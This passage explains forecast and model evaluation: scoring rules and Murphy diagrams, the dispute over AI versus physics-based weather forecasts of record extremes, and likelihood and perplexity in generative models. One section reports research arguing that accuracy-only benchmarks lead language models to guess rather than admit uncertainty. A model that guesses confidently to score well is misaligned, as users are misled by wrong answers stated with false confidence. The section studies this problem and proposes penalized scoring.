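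A and B lead to the same decisions for users with thresholds below 0.8 or above 0.99. Between those values, users of A always take precautions and have one false alarm, while users of B never do and have nine misses. The average elementary scores are 0.2θ for A and 1.8(1 − θ) for B, which are equal at θ = 0.9. A is therefore better for thresholds from 0.8 to 0.9, and B for those from 0.9 to 0.99. When all thresholds are weighted equally, A gains 0.0100 on the first range and loses 0.0081 on the second, so it narrowly wins on the Brier score. Log loss gives more weight to the second range, where B is better. Both have a misclassification rate of 10%.

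A *Murphy diagram* plots each forecaster's average elementary score against θ. The area under a curve is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is lower at every threshold, that forecaster wins under every proper scoring rule and is the better choice for every user of this kind. In the solar-flare comparison, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the forecasts of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration dominated the Korean ones in this way. If two curves cross, as those of A and B do, some proper scores rank one forecaster first and others rank the other first.

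*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) extends this to forecasts of quantities, such as a price or a wind speed. The counterpart of a proper scoring rule is then a *consistent* scoring function. A function is consistent for the mean if forecasting the true mean gives the best expected score. Each elementary score is the loss from an investment decision. A project costs θ, and an investor goes ahead if the forecast revenue x is above θ. If the actual revenue y is on the other side of θ, the investor ends up |y − θ| worse off than someone who knew y in advance. Otherwise the loss is zero. Every function that is consistent for the mean is a weighted average of these losses, and squared error weights them all equally. In practice the curves are estimated from a limited number of forecasts, so Ehm and colleagues also plot the difference between two curves with a 95%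 confidence band. A crossing well inside the band may be noise.

### Patton's three conditions

There are infinitely many scoring functions that are consistent for the mean. They all have the form

L(y, ŷ) = φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − φ′(ŷ)(y − ŷ)

where y is the outcome, ŷ the forecast and φ a convex function. Setting φ(t) = t² gives squared error. Setting φ(t) = −ln t gives a function called QLIKE, which depends only on the ratio of y to ŷ. Suppose one model values a $100,000 apartment at $150,000 and a $1 million house exactly right, while another gets the apartment right and values the house at $1.1 million. Squared error favors the first model, whose only error is half as large in dollars. QLIKE favors the second, with a loss of 0.004 against 0.072, because 10% is a smaller error than 50%.

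Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, worked out when such disagreements are impossible. The ranking of two forecasters by expected squared error is also their ranking under every other function consistent for the mean if three conditions hold:

1. Both models are correct, so that each can give the true mean for someone with that forecaster's information.
2. Neither model has any estimation error in its parameters.
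3. The information is nested, meaning that one forecaster knows everything the other knows.

Under the first two conditions, each forecaster makes the best possible use of their information. Under the third, the better-informed forecaster could ignore the extra information and issue the other's forecast, so using that information can't worsen the expected score under any consistent scoring function. Patton proved similar results for forecasts of quantiles and of whole distributions.

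If any of the conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the function. A and B both break the first condition, since a correct model would have said 0.9. Failure of the third can reverse a ranking on its own. Suppose an event happens half the time. Forecaster C says 0.3 on half the occasions and 0.7 on the other half, and the event happens on 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. Forecaster D says 0.5 on 86% of occasions, and on the other 14% knows for certain whether the event will happen. C has the better Brier score (0.210 against 0.215), but D has the better log loss (0.596 against 0.611). Both forecasters' probabilities are correct given what they know, so the reversal comes from differences in their information, which the two scores weigh differently.

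Real forecasts rarely meet all three conditions. Any model estimated from a limited sample breaks the second, and experts with private data break the third. Patton compared inflation forecasts from two American surveys, one of professional forecasters and one of consumers. The professionals did better under squared error, but the consumers did better under consistent scoring functions that penalized errors in one direction more heavily. Some pairs of individual forecasters also switched places, while others kept the same order under every function in the range Patton tried.

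Patton concluded that whoever commissions forecasts should tell forecasters exactly which scoring function will be used, because asking them to predict the mean isn't enough. That is good advice when the forecasts have one well-defined use. But a public weather service has many users, for whom the same error has very different consequences, so a Murphy diagram is more informative for them than any single scoring function.

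### Calibration and discrimination

A proper score combines calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so that events given a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate occasions when the event is more likely from those when it is less likely. A and B have no discrimination because each gives the same probability every time.

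Dimitriadis and colleagues split a score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the overall frequency of the event. To find the miscalibration, the analyst replaces each forecast with the frequency observed after forecasts like it, making sure that a higher forecast never gets a lower frequency, and measures how much the score improves. Discrimination is how far these corrected forecasts beat the overall frequency. The Brier scores of the four forecasters split up as follows:

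| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |
| B | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1000 |
| C | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.25 | 0.2100 |
| D | 0 | 0.0350 | 0.25 | 0.2150 |

A and B differ only in calibration, while C and D differ only in discrimination. Calibration is usually easier to repair. After enough forecasts, A's users would learn to read 0.99 as 0.9, but relabeling would not tell them which event would be the exception. A buyer who plans to recalibrate the forecasts should therefore rank forecasters by discrimination, and a buyer who will use the forecasts unchanged should rank them by the full score.

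### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In 2026, researchers used different scores to compare AI weather models with physics-based ones and reached opposite conclusions about which are better at forecasting record-breaking weather.

Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. A leading one is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and Aurora learn from decades of past weather, mostly from a reconstruction called ERA5. They now match or beat physics-based models on most overall scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), reports that GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets in tests by GraphCast's developers.

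In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) asked whether this holds for weather more extreme than anything in the training data. For each location on land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017. They looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. In 2020, they found 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, counting each grid cell and time separately.

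Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over all the weather of 2020, but on the record-breaking cases HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at nearly all lead times. The AI models' heat forecasts were too low, and the shortfall grew with the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have trouble extrapolating.

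### Why error on observed records rewards overprediction

The problem with this measure is that it counts only the cases in which a record actually fell. If Y is the temperature, t the old record and x the forecast, the expected squared error on those cases is

E[(x − Y)² | Y > t] = Var(Y | Y > t) + (x − E[Y | Y > t])²

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is zero when x equals the average temperature on record-breaking days, which is always above t. So a forecaster gets the best score by forecasting a record every day, however unlikely one is. Lerch and co-authors named this the *forecaster's dilemma* in 2017.

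Suppose the record temperature is 40°C and, given everything a forecaster can know, tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with a mean of 36°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The temperature then exceeds the record on 2.3% of such days, and its average on those days is 40.75°C.

| Forecast issued every day | Squared error, all days | Squared error, record days only | Threshold-weighted squared error |
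|---|---|---|---|
| 36°C | 4.0 | 23.0 | 0.02 |
| 40.75°C | 26.5 | 0.46 | 6.55 |

The second forecaster raises about 43 false alarms for every real record but is far ahead in the middle column.

The last column shows one remedy. The *threshold-weighted squared error* covers all days but is sensitive only to what happens above the threshold. If x and y are the forecast and the outcome measured from the threshold, so that positive values mean a record, the error is

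- (x − y)² for a hit (both are positive)
- y² for a miss (only y is positive)
- x² − 2xy for a false alarm (only x is positive)
- 0 if neither is positive

This function is consistent for the mean, so it doesn't reward forecasting a record every day, but it can penalize errors of the same size differently. If the forecast is one degree below the record and the outcome is one degree above, the penalty is 1. If the forecast is one degree above and the outcome is one degree below, the penalty is 3. Ordinary squared error would be 4 in both cases. The function also favors models that forecast the mean, as AI models learn to do when their developers train them to minimize squared error.

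The same selection effect makes forecasts look increasingly low on more extreme days. In the example, a forecast of 36°C is correct as a mean, but on average it is 4.7 degrees too low on days above 40°C, 5.6 on days above 41°C and 6.6 on days above 42°C. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives a general proof and concludes that a growing shortfall isn't by itself evidence that a model can't forecast above some limit.

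This explains why the AI forecasts were too low, but not why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop. If it were a random draw from the distribution in the example, then on the days when records fell it would also average 36°C, and its squared error would be 27.0, worse than the mean forecast's 23.0. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information at short lead times, a tendency to forecast too hot, or a favorable choice of reference data to serve as the truth.

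Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran two further checks. They compared how well the models traded off missed records against false alarms, and they scored HRES and a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES did better on both checks, so the reward for overprediction can't be the only reason for their result.

### One set of forecasts, several rankings

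Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested how much the choice of metric matters by holding everything else fixed. (Zhang also led the study that favored HRES.) They scored HRES, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on the same forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022, at lead times of one to ten days. They used the same definition of a record and the same reference data throughout. The reference was the ECMWF analysis, which all four models had also started from.

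On observed records alone, HRES generally had the smallest error for heat, cold and wind at all lead times, which agrees with the earlier study. Under the threshold-weighted error, HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. Even Pangu-Weather, which usually came last on observed records, often beat HRES.

The reason is clear from how often each model forecast a record. These are the figures for heat, converted to numbers per 100 records that occurred:

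| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught nearly twice as many records as Aurora but raised about nine times as many false alarms. The error on observed records excludes false alarms, while the threshold-weighted error weights them heavily. For heat, false alarms made up 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error and 19% of Aurora's.

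Neither metric has the right weights for every user. Going by the table, someone who acts on the forecasts as issued should choose HRES over Aurora if a missed heat record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. A city that can open cooling centers cheaply would probably be above that ratio, and a factory that has to shut down might be below it. Messori and colleagues describe a similar result for ordinary extremes of temperature and wind. HRES was more valuable where protection was cheap relative to the possible loss, and ECMWF's own AI model was more valuable where it was expensive.

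Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted error into miscalibration and discrimination. Discrimination was similar for all the models, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind. Most of the difference in error between models came from miscalibration, which rose sharply for HRES at longer lead times. Calibration here means the forecast equals the mean outcome, which a single physical simulation isn't designed to achieve.

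The ranking under either metric therefore matters less to a user who can recalibrate the forecasts. In an earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method before scoring them. GraphCast and FuXi were then more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings, including records. The study fitted the conversion on the same data it used for scoring, so the results show how much information the forecasts contained, which may be more than a weather service could have extracted in advance.

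### Probabilistic forecasts and the choice of truth

Researchers can avoid comparing a mean with a single simulation by comparing forecasts that each give a range of outcomes. ECMWF runs an *ensemble* of 50 simulations that start from slightly different conditions, and newer AI models produce ensembles too. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared the ECMWF ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022.

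In three-day forecasts of whether a heat record would be broken, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every ECMWF simulation, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the ECMWF figure to between 9% and 16%, but it improved the ensemble's Brier score by only 14%, leaving it behind both AI models.

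A model can earn a better tail score without forecasting records better. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's, scoring days with records separately from days without. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 21% better than ECMWF's ensemble on a threshold-weighted score for heat, but 3% worse on record-breaking days alone. About 99% of its gain came from days with no record, when it gave a record a lower probability. This is valuable to anyone harmed by false alarms, but it is weaker evidence that the model can foresee unprecedented heat. For cold far beyond the old records, however, all four AI ensembles did better than ECMWF's on the record-breaking days.

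The rankings also depend on which data the forecasts are scored against. Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so researchers usually compare forecasts with reconstructions like ERA5 or with the ECMWF analysis, and the two often disagree about extremes. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

Van Velthoven and colleagues showed how much this can matter when they re-examined the 2020 forecasts of HRES and three AI models on a coarser grid than the original study used. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, in °C) two days ahead on heat records identified in ERA5. Both columns use the same forecasts and cases.

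| Model | Error measured against ERA5 | Error measured against the ECMWF analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES moves from last place to first. The same happens over all days, so the reversal isn't specific to extremes. AI models trained on ERA5 reproduce ERA5's quirks, and HRES shares the quirks of the analysis it starts from. For wind, however, HRES had the smallest error on observed records whichever dataset was used.

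Weather station measurements provide a more independent check, although both datasets use them. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 stations and again found the two AI ensembles ahead on heat records, by 7% to 10% at three days and by 16% to 19% at three and a half days. This makes the AI advantage on heat more convincing than the results against either dataset alone, though the evidence comes from a single year.

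Messori and colleagues nevertheless concluded in November 2026 that physics-based models still have the advantage in forecasting record-breaking weather. They reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and left out preprints, where many of the opposing results had appeared. They also noted that nearly all the published tests on records had used AI models trained on squared error that issue a single forecast. For probabilistic forecasts of record heat, the newer evidence favors AI. For wind, the results are mixed, and HRES still has smaller errors on observed records after the change of reference data.

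### Guesses and abstentions

When a language model is unsure of the answer to a factual question, it can guess and risk being wrong, or say that it doesn't know and risk withholding a correct answer. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, which gives zero points for both a wrong answer and an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that under this metric a guess can never lower the score and will sometimes raise it. The paper argues that tuning models to do well on such benchmarks produces models that guess.

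OpenAI's article about the paper gives figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions on which another language model marks the answers:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy, o4-mini wins by 2 points, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs λ points. The average scores are 0.24 − 0.75λ for o4-mini and 0.22 − 0.26λ for GPT-5-thinking-mini, and they are equal when

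λ = (0.24 − 0.22) / (0.75 − 0.26) ≈ 0.04

GPT-5-thinking-mini ranks ahead of o4-mini if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a correct one, is above about 0.04. Because the percentages are rounded, the exact threshold could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06, but even 0.06 is a very small penalty. At λ = 1, o4-mini scores −0.51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −0.04, so a model that refused to answer anything would beat both with a score of 0. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores above 0 only if λ is below about 0.85, and o4-mini only if it is below 0.32.

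Exams for people have long included such penalties. Until 2016, the SAT, an American college admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-choice question, so a blind guess gained nothing on average (1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0).

Kalai and co-authors propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, in the question itself. If a model's confidence in its answer is p, its expected gain from answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ). To ask for answers only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. This is the same ratio of penalties as in the elementary scores, with a wrong answer as the false alarm and a withheld correct answer as the miss. An examiner could repeat the test at several values of t and plot the results, much as in a Murphy diagram.

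The break-even penalty of 0.04 corresponds to a confidence of about 4%, so accuracy ranks these two models the same way as a user who would want an answer even if it had only a 4% chance of being right. This calculation assumes that a penalty wouldn't change the models' behavior. Neither model was told of a penalty, and o4-mini might have abstained more often if it had been. How well a model could adjust to a stated penalty would depend on its calibration, since a model that is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time would keep answering when it should abstain.

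Some benchmarks already penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Scores can range from −100 to 100. In the first results, xAI's Grok 4 gave the most correct answers, but Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Only three of the models tested scored above zero, which is what a model would score if it never answered.

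## Likelihood, sample quality and usefulness in generative models

A *generative model* produces new data that resemble its training data, such as images or text. Researchers compare these models by the likelihood they assign to data they were not trained on, by how realistic their output looks, and by how well they perform a practical task. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that these criteria can be nearly independent when the data have many dimensions, as images do.

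Likelihood here means the average log-likelihood of images outside the training data, which is log loss with the sign reversed. With logarithms to base 2, log loss is roughly the number of bits a compression program using the model's probabilities would need per image. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If the model treats all 256 numbers as equally likely, the program needs 8 bits per value, and with a better model it needs fewer.

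Many image models treat pixel values as continuous, although the data contain only whole numbers. Such a model could increase its likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower spikes at those numbers. Researchers prevent this by adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each value. The resulting score is never better than the model's log-likelihood on the original whole numbers.

### A store of photographs and a mixture with noise

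Suppose a model simply stores N training images, x₁ to x_N. To produce an image, it picks one of them at random and adds noise too faint to see. Its density is

q(x) = (1/N) Σ Normal(x; xₙ, ε²I)

where each term is a normal distribution centered on a stored image, with a standard deviation of ε for every value. The samples look like real photographs because they almost are. But a new photograph isn't close to any stored one. If ε is one brightness level and even the closest stored image typically differs by 30 levels per value, the model needs at least 30²/2 + 0.92 ≈ 451 nats per value. (A *nat* is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) That is 650 bits, against 8 for blind guessing.

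The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Let p be a model with excellent likelihood and q one that produces only noise. A third model uses p 1% of the time and q the other 99%, so nearly all its samples are noise. Its log-likelihood on any image is

log[0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x)] ≥ log[0.01p(x)] = log p(x) − log 100

The mixture therefore loses at most log 100 = 4.61 nats per image, or about 0.002 bits for each of the image's 3,072 values, however bad q is. Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of different models on images of this size can differ by thousands of nats, so the loss would hardly affect a ranking.

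If q is the store of photographs instead of noise, the mixture produces convincing samples at least 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood still falls by at most 4.61 nats. Any model can therefore be changed to produce realistic samples with almost no loss of likelihood. The table assumes that p uses 3 bits per value.

| Model | Samples | Bits per value on new images |
|---|---|---|
| p alone | Depends on p | 3 |
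| 1% p, 99% noise | Noise 99% of the time | At most 3.002 |
| 1% p, 99% stored photographs | Convincing at least 99% of the time | At most 3.002 |
| Stored photographs alone | Convincing | At least 650 |

### Why the noisy mixture still classifies well

The mixture with noise looks useless, but it can label images almost as well as p can. Suppose that p and q each also give probabilities for a label y, such as "cat" or "truck". The mixture's joint density for an image and its label is

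0.01p(x)p(y | x) + 0.99q(x)q(y | x)

To get the label probabilities for a particular image, divide this by the mixture's density for the image, 0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x). The result is

αp(y | x) + (1 − α)q(y | x), where α = 1 / (1 + 99q(x)/p(x))

α is the weight on the good model's labels. It is 1% before the image is known, but rises almost to 1 for a real image, which is far more probable under p than under noise. If the image takes 3 bits per value under p and 8 under noise, the difference is 5 × 3,072 = 15,360 bits, and 1 − α is smaller than 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰. Even if the log-likelihood were only 10 nats higher under p, α would be 0.995.

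The same argument applies to filling in missing pixels or removing noise, because in each case the model starts from part of a real image. Samples generated from scratch are therefore poor evidence of how well a model does these tasks. In restored images, though, realism and accuracy can conflict in a way that no model can avoid.

### A score on which the truth loses

Some models, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs), can produce samples but give no usable formula for their likelihood. A GAN trains one network to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones. Researchers used to estimate these models' likelihood with *Parzen windows*. They drew samples from the model, usually 10,000, placed a narrow normal distribution on each, and calculated the log-likelihood of test images under the average of these distributions.

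Theis and colleagues showed that this estimate can be far from the real log-likelihood even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels and a very large number of samples. A biased estimate could still rank models correctly, so they also compared scores on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

| Source of the samples | Parzen-window estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| k-means | 313 |
| GMMN + AE | 282 |
| Real training images (the true distribution) | 243 |
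| GAN | 225 |
| Diffusion | 220 |
| Deep GSN | 214 |
| GMMN | 147 |
| DBN | 138 |
| Stacked CAE | 121 |

The winner barely counts as a model, since it only picks one of 10,000 images at random. K-means, a method that sorts data into clusters, produced these images by averaging the training images in each cluster. The winner's true log-likelihood is minus infinity because it gives zero density to any image outside those 10,000.

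The averages probably score better than real digits because they are closer to new digits. If the images in a cluster vary around their average with variance s², the expected squared distance from a new image is 2s² to another real image but only about s² to the average. Under a proper scoring rule, nothing could score better in expectation than real data. The Parzen-window estimate is improper, and Theis and colleagues recommend avoiding it.

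### One broad fit or one good peak

The choice of training criterion also affects which kind of failure a model has. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round normal distribution to data with more than one peak, using three measures of the distance between the data distribution p and the model q:

- *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) is the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over the data. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing average log-likelihood.
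- *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) is the average of two KL divergences, one from p and one from q, to an equal mixture of p and q. GANs approximately minimize it in theory.
- *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares how similar samples from p and q are to each other and among themselves.

The KL fit was broad and covered all the data, but it put much of its probability in regions with no data. The JSD and MMD fits each matched one peak well and missed the rest.

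As a one-dimensional example, suppose half the data come from a normal distribution centered on −10 and half from one centered on 10, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Fitted normal distribution | Average log-likelihood (nats) | JSD (nats) | Samples within 3 of a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 10.05 | −3.7 | 0.40 | 29% |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 1 | −101.4 | 0.22 | 99.7% |

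The broad distribution scores far better on likelihood, because log q(x) falls without limit when a model misses a peak. The distribution on one peak scores better on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 and so penalizes missing half the data much less. Samples from the one-peak distribution also look much more like real data.

With unlimited data and a model that can match the true distribution, all three criteria would lead to the same fit. They disagree here because the model is misspecified. Which fit is better depends on the use. A compression program must assign reasonable probability to every image it may have to store, while a program that repairs a damaged photograph may only have to produce one plausible result.

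### Do real image models behave like this?

The constructed examples prove that a model can have good likelihood and poor samples, or the reverse. But they include a model that outputs noise 99% of the time, which nobody would deploy, so they don't prove that likelihood and sample quality are unrelated among models people build.

A 2013 experiment by Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge found that models with higher likelihood tended to produce image patches that people more often mistook for pieces of real photographs. Theis and colleagues, who include Bethge, give two reasons why this correlation may not generalize. First, the patches were small, while the constructed examples depend on high dimension. Second, all the models were fitted by minimizing KL divergence, so they would tend to make the same kind of mistake. A comparison that included models trained on other criteria might show no correlation.

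Memorization is the more realistic danger. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) compares a GAN with a "model" that just returns its training images. It uses two popular metrics, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which are both based on statistics of an image classifier's responses. The training images scored much better than the GAN on both, with an Inception Score of 11.3 against the GAN's 6.49 (higher is better) and an FID on test data of 5.63 against 38.6 (lower is better).

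Gulrajani and colleagues also explain why such metrics miss memorization. Suppose a metric needs only m samples from a model for an accurate estimate. If the model has memorized m² images, a draw of m of them will probably contain no repeats, so it will look like a draw from a model that never repeats an image. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so any metric that needs only about 220 samples would have this weakness.

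The remedy is a metric that uses far more samples. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a separate network to tell a model's images from real ones, a method that can use about ten million examples. On test data, the GAN scored better than the memorized images, 12.9 to 14.7 (lower is better).

Looking for copies by eye is less reliable. Researchers often print generated images next to the closest training images. But Theis and colleagues found that shifting a picture by two pixels could be enough to change which training image was closest, so a model that stored slightly shifted photographs would pass this check.

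### Perplexity and task performance

Language models generate text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The usual measure of likelihood for them is *perplexity*, which *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token i after seeing the earlier ones. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is simply log loss per token, so both rank models in the same order.

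The mixture argument also applies to text. A model that wrote gibberish in 99% of its documents could have a log-perplexity only 0.0046 higher than a good model's on documents of 1,000 tokens. As with images, whether likelihood and sample quality differ this much among real models is a separate question.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that perplexity should become a shared measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results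 in mathematics.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that perplexity can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. The Japanese article oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models, with a general capability index:

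| Model | Log-perplexity (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |

GPT-4.5 ranks first on perplexity but third on the index. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same perplexity but are 22 points apart on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. The table therefore compares two stages of development. It shows that perplexity is a poor way to rank finished products, but it isn't evidence that perplexity misranks models straight after pretraining.

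Perplexity accounts for differences in capability scores much better when combined with a rough measure of later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights using two variables, the log-perplexity of the base model and the release date of the finished model. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. That figure measures fit to these models rather than accuracy on new ones, but two random variables would account for only about 11% on average. At the same perplexity, later models scored 6.9 points higher per year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), so two models with equal perplexity released 18 months apart would differ by about 10 points.

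Perplexities are also hard to compare between developers because their models split text into tokens differently. If two models give a sentence the same total probability, e⁻²⁰, but one splits it into ten tokens and the other into eight, their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Ivanov corrected for this difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how text is split into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

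Even for closely related models, how well perplexity predicts performance depends on the task. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested language models for finance after different methods had compressed them to save memory. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the methods in the same order as their average loss of performance on classification tasks, but not on questions that required numerical answers. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on all the numerical results. Wanda preserved much of the classification performance but little of the numerical performance, a difference that a single perplexity score can't show.

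*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared models trained on text with extra material for particular parts of speech, such as verbs, against matched models trained without it. Improvements in perplexity correlated only moderately with improvements in accuracy on seven tasks. Some models improved only in perplexity and others only in accuracy. The correlation is reportedly stronger when every model is fine-tuned on a task before being tested on it.

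Perplexity and accuracy can also rank models differently because perplexity depends on how confident a model is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) points out that a less accurate model can have lower perplexity if its confidence is better calibrated. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident, and the other is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident. Their perplexities are 1.60 and 1.53, so the less accurate model ranks higher on perplexity.

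Researchers also use perplexity to judge a piece of text, rather than a model, by how probable the text is under a language model. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored several sample passages this way. A passage full of repetitions and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. A dull sample can therefore easily be more probable than a good one.

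### Better predictors of text, worse predictors of readers

Psychologists also use language models to study reading. People generally read less predictable words more slowly, so a model's *surprisal*, −log p(word | earlier words), should help predict reading times. For years, models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse among newer models. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, the largest with 66 billion parameters. One dataset recorded how long 181 people took to read stories word by word, and the other recorded the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. For each model, they measured how much its surprisal improved a regression that already included basic variables such as word length.

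In every model family, the smallest model fit reading times best, and larger models with lower perplexity fit them less well. The pattern didn't hold between families, since OPT models generally had both lower perplexity and a better fit than GPT-2 models of similar size. The larger models' errors were concentrated in names, nouns and adjectives, which they made look too easy to read, presumably because they had learned from far more text than any person reads.

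The amount of training data explains much of the conflict with earlier work. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models' fit to human reading times peaked after about two billion tokens of training and then declined. Earlier studies had often used models that hadn't reached that point.

Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, ruled out memorization of the test passages as the main reason larger models fit reading data worse. They trained three new models, with 28 to 162 million parameters, on text that had almost no overlap with five reading datasets. The larger models still fitted all five datasets worse. When the researchers deliberately trained the models on the test passages, the effect became stronger, so memorization can exaggerate it.

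The most important revision to earlier findings came from examining all of a model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. Earlier studies had used only the last layer's prediction. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) extracted predictions from every layer of 21 models and found that internal layers of larger models fitted human data as well as smaller models did, or better. For the eye movements of people reading editorials, surprisal from the second fifth of the layers improved the fit about 1.7 times as much as surprisal from the last fifth.

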